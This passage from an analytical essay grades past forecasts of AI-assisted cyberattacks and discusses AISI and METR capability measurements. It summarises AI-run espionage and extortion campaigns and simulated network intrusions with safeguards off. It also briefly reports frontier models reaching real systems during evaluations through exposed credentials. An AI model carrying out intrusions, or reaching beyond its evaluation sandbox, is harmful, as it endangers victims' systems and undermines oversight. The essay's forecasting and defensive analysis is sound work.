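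The two British bodies' forecasts aren't really independent. The government's paper drew on intelligence assessments, quite possibly including the NCSC's, and the NCSC published its forecast only three months later. Much of the difference between their track records comes from which predictions each chose to write down.

Cantos and colleagues at Mandiant were right about timing, and about the direction of change in their comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. But only one of their forecasts can be graded, and it has no deadline, so the grader has to choose one. That is too little evidence to rank them above or below the UK government.

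The IT managers were right that attackers would use ChatGPT but were too early in expecting a successful attack to be publicly credited to it. BlackBerry gives no reasons for their dates, so there is no reasoning to judge. A Brier score wouldn't help much either, because the range of 39–89% for the two-year forecast gives a squared error between 0.15 and 0.79. The managers may have been fairly sensible or badly overconfident.

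Most security companies that warned about AI got the direction right but gave too little detail to score. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2024*, published in late 2023, is one of the better examples. It predicted that attackers would send convincing, personalized emails to large numbers of people and that criminals would sell AI services on underground forums. Both happened to some extent. It also pointed out that attackers might not need a malicious model, since asking an ordinary one to draft an invoice reminder isn't suspicious. This was a good guess about how attackers would use AI. But the forecast gives no probabilities and no indication of how much damage to expect. It also isn't fully independent, because Google owns Mandiant and the document repeats the comparison with Metasploit almost word for word.

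The sceptics were mostly right about conditions in 2023. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reports on four criminal forums in November 2023. Two of them had fewer than 100 posts about AI, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. The few examples of AI-written malware and attack tools were proofs of concept, and unskilled users often couldn't understand the errors in their code. These findings are useful evidence about 2023, but they are hardly a forecast. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* hardly made a prediction either, beyond the "(yet)" in its title. It found many criminals still sceptical, though attitudes had shifted slightly.

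Michael Mumcuoglu of CardinalOps predicted that poor quality would keep limiting AI-assisted attacks in 2024. This was broadly right for malware but looks doubtful for phishing, because in a small trial that year an AI tool got as many clicks as human experts did.

### Changing the rules

At the deadline, the UK government ranks first and the IT managers last, with Mandiant and the NCSC in between. The table below shows whether this order changes under different rules.

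| Rule | UK government | NCSC | Mandiant | IT managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts at the deadline | 3 right, 1 partly right | 2 right, 3 partly right, 2 wrong, 2 impossible to judge | 1 right | 1 wrong, 1 impossible to judge |
| Every attack or case used as evidence needs a second, independent source | 3 right, 1 impossible to judge | 2 right, 3 partly right, 4 impossible to judge | 1 right | 1 wrong, 1 impossible to judge |
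| Deadline of December 2026 | 1 right, 3 wrong | 4 partly right, 5 wrong | 1 wrong | 1 right, 1 partly right |
| Only the parts of claims with a stated probability or share | 1 right, 1 partly right | 3 right, 2 partly right, 1 wrong | Nothing to grade | 1 wrong, 1 impossible to judge |

A stricter evidence rule helps the NCSC most. The NCSC's two failures rest on the extortion case and the espionage campaign of 2025, and Anthropic is the only first-hand source for both. Without them, nothing in its forecast is clearly wrong, and the mean Brier score for the remaining three official claims is 0.060. But the rule is biased towards cautious forecasters. It excludes even a well-described attack if only one company saw it, while a forecast that something won't happen counts as correct as long as nobody reports otherwise.

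**A later deadline** reverses the ranking and puts the managers first, but this shouldn't be taken as a sign of skill. Eight verdicts get worse between the deadline and December 2026, all on claims that something wouldn't happen or would stay limited. Three get better, all on claims that something was happening or would happen. Extra time gives an event more chances to occur, so it can only help forecasters who predicted the event and hurt those who ruled it out. The dates were the substance of the managers' forecast, and ignoring them turns it into the much safer prediction that somebody would eventually use ChatGPT in a successful attack. It would be equally unfair to assign the UK government a Brier error of 0.49 for full automation in 2026, because it would presumably have given a probability above 30% if asked in 2023 about the end of 2026.

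Leaving out vague claims removes all of Mandiant's claims and half of the government's, including two of the government's three successes. The NCSC then looks about as good as the government, because its phishing and software-flaw claims are reduced to the prediction that AI would help. The government's lead at the deadline therefore depends on claims it made without giving a probability.

The only conclusion that holds under most of these changes is that the British forecasts were good on direction and reasonable on timing up to their deadlines, while the managers' forecasts were too early. There isn't enough evidence here to tell whether the UK government forecast better than the NCSC.

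### How a vague forecaster can score well

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on a fixed question, but it doesn't stop forecasters from choosing easy questions. The UK government was also almost certain that better language models would come out and that unanticipated threats would emerge, neither of which was much in doubt. Adding these two predictions to the four official claims would improve the mean score from 0.226 to 0.151, though neither would help a defender.

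Forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting until a question is about to close. The closing forecast on Metaculus of 0.4% for a major cyberattack that used a language model earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.000016. A few months earlier, Manifold's copy of the question stood at 30%, which would have earned 0.09.

A forecast can also be hard to score because it makes two claims that can't easily both be wrong. The NCSC wrote that advanced uses were highly likely to remain with actors who had data, expertise and resources. It also saw a "realistic possibility", meaning 40–50%, that these factors "may become less important over time". The NCSC was probably being careful, and the passage is sensible advice. But a defender of the forecast can quote the first sentence if advanced uses stay with those actors and the second if they spread. The second gives no date and is hedged twice,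 with "realistic possibility" and "may", so it can hardly be wrong.

The safest way to avoid a bad score is to give no probabilities, as Mandiant and nearly all the security companies did. One remedy is to treat a missing probability as 50%. On the four official claims, every forecaster who gave no probabilities would then score 0.25, slightly worse than the British government's 0.226. This is crude, since nobody asked Mandiant those four questions, but at least it doesn't penalize forecasters for giving probabilities.

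The NCSC's newest forecasts vary just as much in how easy they are to grade. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and the annual review published in the same month both look ahead to 2028. According to Constantin, the review calls it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure. That forecast has a date, a probability and a recognisable event, and lacks only a definition of "AI-powered". The review also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by then. A grader in 2028 would first have to decide how often counts as "routinely", and whether these states were already meeting that standard in 2026.

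## Which kinds of reasoning held up

Forecasters can be right for bad reasons, so their arguments are a better guide to the next forecast than their scores. Most of the predictions from 2023 and January 2024 were based on seven arguments.

| Argument | Main users | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies known methods before it creates new ones | UK government, NCSC | Still holds in December 2026 |
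| Attackers adopt what is cheap and already works | UK government, NCSC | Still holds, but it now favours AI |
| What investigators see today will continue | Cantos and colleagues | About two years |
| AI will spread as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike did | Cantos and colleagues | Fitted poorly until 2026, then well |
| Once a model can do something, attackers will soon do it | Europol, Check Point | Too early in 2023, better since 2025 |
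| Advanced use needs private training data and rare expertise | NCSC | Until mid-2025 for data; expertise still matters for difficult attacks |
| No breakthrough will occur within the period | NCSC | Arguably to the deadline, but parts of the forecast failed anyway |

### Known methods before new ones

This argument has held for three years because victims have left so many old weaknesses in place. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin reports that Horne blamed flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on a huge scale. Martin also cites the NCSC's example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but now takes minutes to find.

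However, the argument doesn't show how large the effect will be. Either a 10% rise or a tenfold rise in ordinary attacks would confirm it. Anyone it reassured in 2023 would have been badly prepared for the extortionist who used familiar methods against 17 organisations in about a month.

Trend Micro made much the same prediction for a worse reason. It thought AI couldn't invent attacks because a model only recombines its training data. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of them found routes AISI hadn't intended. The models did more than repeat old attacks, though they didn't invent a new kind.

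If Trend Micro was right, attackers with AI would be stuck once organisations fixed their old weaknesses. But if attackers use known methods only because those still work, they would then start looking for new ones.

### Cheap and proven methods

In 2023 this argument supported the sceptics, because people had to correct chatbots' mistakes, while stolen passwords and rented ransomware worked well. By 2026 it favoured AI, because an agent had solved all of RAND's challenges for less than $20, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest successful run on Zero Energy at about $50.

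Simple methods of breaking in also work for AI agents. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The reasoning is sound and fits what criminals did long before generative AI. But a forecaster who used it in 2023 needed to estimate when AI would become cheaper than the alternatives, and none of the graded forecasts includes such an estimate.

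### What investigators see today

Cantos and colleagues had the best evidence of anyone in 2023, and they were right not to assume that a new technology would immediately change attackers' habits. But a forecast that expects the present to continue will miss the year when things change. If Mandiant had repeated its forecast each August, each time covering the next 12 months, it would have been right in 2024 and 2025 and wrong in 2026, the only one of those years when defenders needed a warning.

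Something similar happened in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By late September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but Martin noted that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, had been right to look beyond the earlier figures and expect such attacks to grow, which he did because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could.

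In its later publications, Google went in less than two years from finding that AI was not yet a game-changer for hackers to announcing the era of autonomous attacks. Each statement fitted what Google had seen, but Google reported each change only after it had happened. Mandiant's short-term judgement of "limited" use did not last, while its long-term comparison with Metasploit looks better now than when it was written.

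### The comparison with Metasploit

The comparison contains the predictions that criminals would take over tools made for legitimate security testers and that the harm would come from more people using existing techniques. Both fit very well with the autumn of 2026, when attackers used free security-testing frameworks against familiar weaknesses.

The comparison looked much less convincing for the first two years. Criminals were selling chatbots such as WormGPT, but these mostly helped with emails and simple scripts. Someone grading the predictions in early 2025 could reasonably have dismissed the comparison.

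The comparison with Metasploit also understates what agents do, since they can make decisions that Metasploit users must make themselves. A toolkit improves only when its developers update it, while an agent framework can improve whenever its user connects it to a better model.

### From capability to use

Europol and Check Point reasoned from what ChatGPT could do to what criminals would soon do with it. That inference is risky, as an example in Mandiant's forecast shows. At a 2016 security conference, researchers presented an AI tool that picked valuable targets on Twitter and wrote them phishing messages based on their earlier posts. Seven years later, Cantos and colleagues still found little use of AI in intrusions. Attackers presumably had no need for it, because ordinary phishing worked.

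The delay has become much shorter since 2025, and attackers have sometimes acted before a model looked ready. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, under a tight limit on how much text the model could process. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, the same month it detected the espionage campaign GTG-1002. Attackers can use a model this limited for espionage because they can let it try again and have a person check the results, so a defender who waited for models to become reliable would have been late.

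Test results can also make attacks seem closer than they are. In the Zero Energy test, nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and, as Thesis9 points out, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A capability test can show that a kind of attack has become possible, but when it becomes common also depends on whether attackers can get the model and whether it works better than what they already have.

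### The training-data argument

The NCSC's case for expecting advanced uses to stay rare was the most detailed argument in any of these forecasts. It assumed that AI could do advanced work only after training on good examples, and that few attackers had the data, money and expertise for this. The NCSC even thought the barriers to scaling up automated reconnaissance, social engineering and malware were "all primarily related to data".

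This was a reasonable view in January 2024, because training a specialised model is the obvious solution when a general one can't do the job. GPT-4 was poor at building exploits, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10% in early 2024.

The premise about training turned out to be wrong. General models became good at hacking as they became good at programming, and attackers only needed access to them. The research non-profit METR has the longest series of measurements. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and used those times to work out each model's "50% time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

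| When | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Apprentice-level cyber tasks (AISI) | Just over 10% completed |
| March 2025 | Time horizon on software tasks (METR) | About 1 hour |
| Late 2025 | Apprentice-level cyber tasks (AISI) | 50% completed |
| January 2026 | Time horizon on software tasks (METR) | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Time horizon on software tasks (METR) | About 12 hours |
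| May 2026 | Two simulated company networks without defenders (AISI) | Claude Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10 |
| November 2026 | Time horizon on new, harder software tasks (METR) | Up to 27 hours |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (AISI) | Two models succeeded in every completed run |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months three months later.

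These measurements are less precise than they appear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models have nearly as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. AISI's task set includes only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

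The NCSC's argument would fail even if the true horizon in November 2026 were 12 hours instead of 27, because attackers would still have had access to general models far more capable than any available in January 2024.

The change came from better models and from the agents developers built around them, mostly to help honest programmers. Attackers could use the same products or connect a model to hacking tools themselves. The group behind GTG-1002, for example, didn't have to train a model.

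Collections of exploits may have mattered so little because labs can train models to hack by trial and error, instead of relying only on human examples. This works when a computer can easily check whether an attempt succeeded, and Steinhardt pointed out in 2023 that hacking meets this condition. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can also check answers easily. That finding isn't about hacking, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits AISI's results.

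The part of the argument about expertise has held up better. Two of the most impressive small operations of 2026 involved skilled people, and the PHP exploits that worked best came from experts. The argument may still be true of the most capable states, which could have trained powerful private models. Outsiders cannot check this, because a state with such a model would hide it.

The NCSC could have found the weak point in its reasoning without evidence from 2025. It had noted that public models were already good enough for targeted phishing, so it could have asked how soon they would be good enough for harder operations. It also left out of its key judgements its caveat about data and expertise becoming less important.

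### "No significant breakthrough"

The NCSC's assumption arguably held, since by January 2026 no AI system had clearly transformed society in the sense the NCSC had defined. But its forecasts on lateral movement and advanced uses had already failed. The assumption covered the risk of a transformative system, and steady improvement was enough to make the forecasts wrong without one.

Models can improve a lot in two years without a breakthrough, so the lack of one is a poor reason to expect little change. If the length of task that a model can manage doubles every 8 months, it grows 8-fold in two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold. These figures don't measure what happened over the NCSC's two years, because AISI's estimates cover only the period since late 2024.

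Small improvements in per-step reliability also have a large effect on long attacks. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes the whole chain about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 99% per step, it completes the chain about 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, so their actual success rates differ, but this effect helps explain why full automation could look hopeless one year and succeed the next. It may also partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. In December 2026 the NCSC called the latest advance a "major step change", though a sudden improvement on one test doesn't necessarily mean the underlying trend has changed.

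The UK government reasoned better in October 2023, because it expected AI models to improve but acknowledged that it didn't know how much they would help with cyberattacks in practice.

Steinhardt extended the trend, but even he seems to have been too cautious about autonomy. He guessed that the leading model of 2030 would do several days of human work before someone had to steer it. METR's 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, and a model reached it about three years early. The two measures aren't identical, since a model can fail half the time and still meet METR's.

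Extending a trend works best when forecasters don't overreact to the latest data point. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although it came from a harder set of tasks.

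### How the NCSC revised its forecast

The NCSC updated its January 2024 assessment in May 2025, before either of the Anthropic cases that provided the strongest evidence against the original. Comparing the two assessments shows which arguments the NCSC had dropped by then.

| Subject | NCSC, January 2024 | NCSC, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI helps most | Social engineering | Highly likely to be finding software flaws and writing exploits |
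| Which models attackers need | Training on good data remains crucial to 2025 | Most groups almost certain to use or adapt commercial and open-source models |
| Who can make advanced use of AI | Highly likely only those with good data, expertise and resources | Only highly capable states can use its "full potential" in the near term |
| Evading detection | Malware could do this only if the model had trained on good exploit data | Skilled attackers highly likely to use AI-enabled automation to help with this by 2027 |
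| The role of people | Malware, flaw research and lateral movement still rely on human expertise | Skilled people must stay involved; fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 |
| Time to install security updates | Already shrinking, and AI highly likely to make this worse | Down to days, and AI almost certain to shorten it further |
| Help for novices | Significant uplift in phishing, from a low base | Uplift from a low base, through AI tools that skilled criminals offer as a service |
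| New kinds of attack | Threat comes from better versions of existing techniques | Same expectation, to 2027 |
| Surprises | Assumes no significant breakthrough | "Technical surprise is likely" |

The NCSC's biggest change was about software flaws. In 2024 it expected AI to give attackers only limited help with them, but 16 months later it expected this to become the most important use of AI. It also dropped most of its training-data argument, which it now applied only to the most capable states. Both revisions were good, and the NCSC made them before public evidence made them necessary.

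The new assessment is also harder to prove wrong. It has no table of uplift ratings and doesn't mention lateral movement, the subject of one of the NCSC's clearest failures. Nobody can observe whether a state is using the "full potential" of AI. It is odd that so many of the other judgements are "almost certain" if technical surprise is only "likely" to be avoided by luck.

The next full assessment came 18 months later, in November 2026. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. Defenders therefore can't rely on the latest official assessment alone, however good it was when it came out. Shorter updates between full assessments help. For example, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that earlier in 2026 the NCSC judged that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known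 flaws in old technology at scale.

### Luck and lessons from one case

The seven arguments amount to far fewer than seven independent tests, because all were checked against the same three years and one development determined most of the results. During 2025, coding agents became good enough to carry out much of an intrusion. That ended the period of limited use, undermined the training-data argument and enabled the frameworks that made the Metasploit comparison look apt.

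Some of the successful predictions also involved luck. The UK government had a good reason to doubt that AI would fully automate hacking, because the techniques were immature, but its deadline fell after a case that came close and before the first confirmed one. Mandiant benefited from leaving "near term" undefined.

Three lessons each rest on a single case. The Metasploit comparison succeeded because of one wave of free frameworks, most of it due to ARTEX. Many attacks contradicted the training-data argument, but they had only one cause, the rapid improvement of general models that anyone could buy or download. If labs had kept their best models private, or progress had stalled, the argument might have held for years. The change from limited to widespread use has happened only once, so it is little evidence of how much warning defenders would get of another such change.

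It is much safer to conclude that attackers prefer cheap, familiar methods. This holds for spies, extortionists and novices, and it was true of the attack on Ireland's health service, which happened before ChatGPT existed.

### A checklist for new forecasts

1. Does the forecast give an event, a date and a probability? It is worth checking the assessment itself, because headlines drop the probability. The title of NCSC's *Cyber chief* has Britain "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", while the review behind it calls one such attack highly likely.
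2. How much better will models be at the deadline if they keep improving at the measured rate? If the argument works only for today's models, it is a description of the present.
3. Could attackers rent, download or steal whatever the forecaster thinks they lack?
4. What do attackers use now, and will AI be cheaper or better than that by the deadline?
5. If the forecast relies on observed attacks, how old are they, and would investigators have noticed the use of AI?
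6. If it relies on a test, were there defenders and working safeguards, and could the attackers in question get the same model?
7. Which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong, and has the forecaster explained what would happen then?
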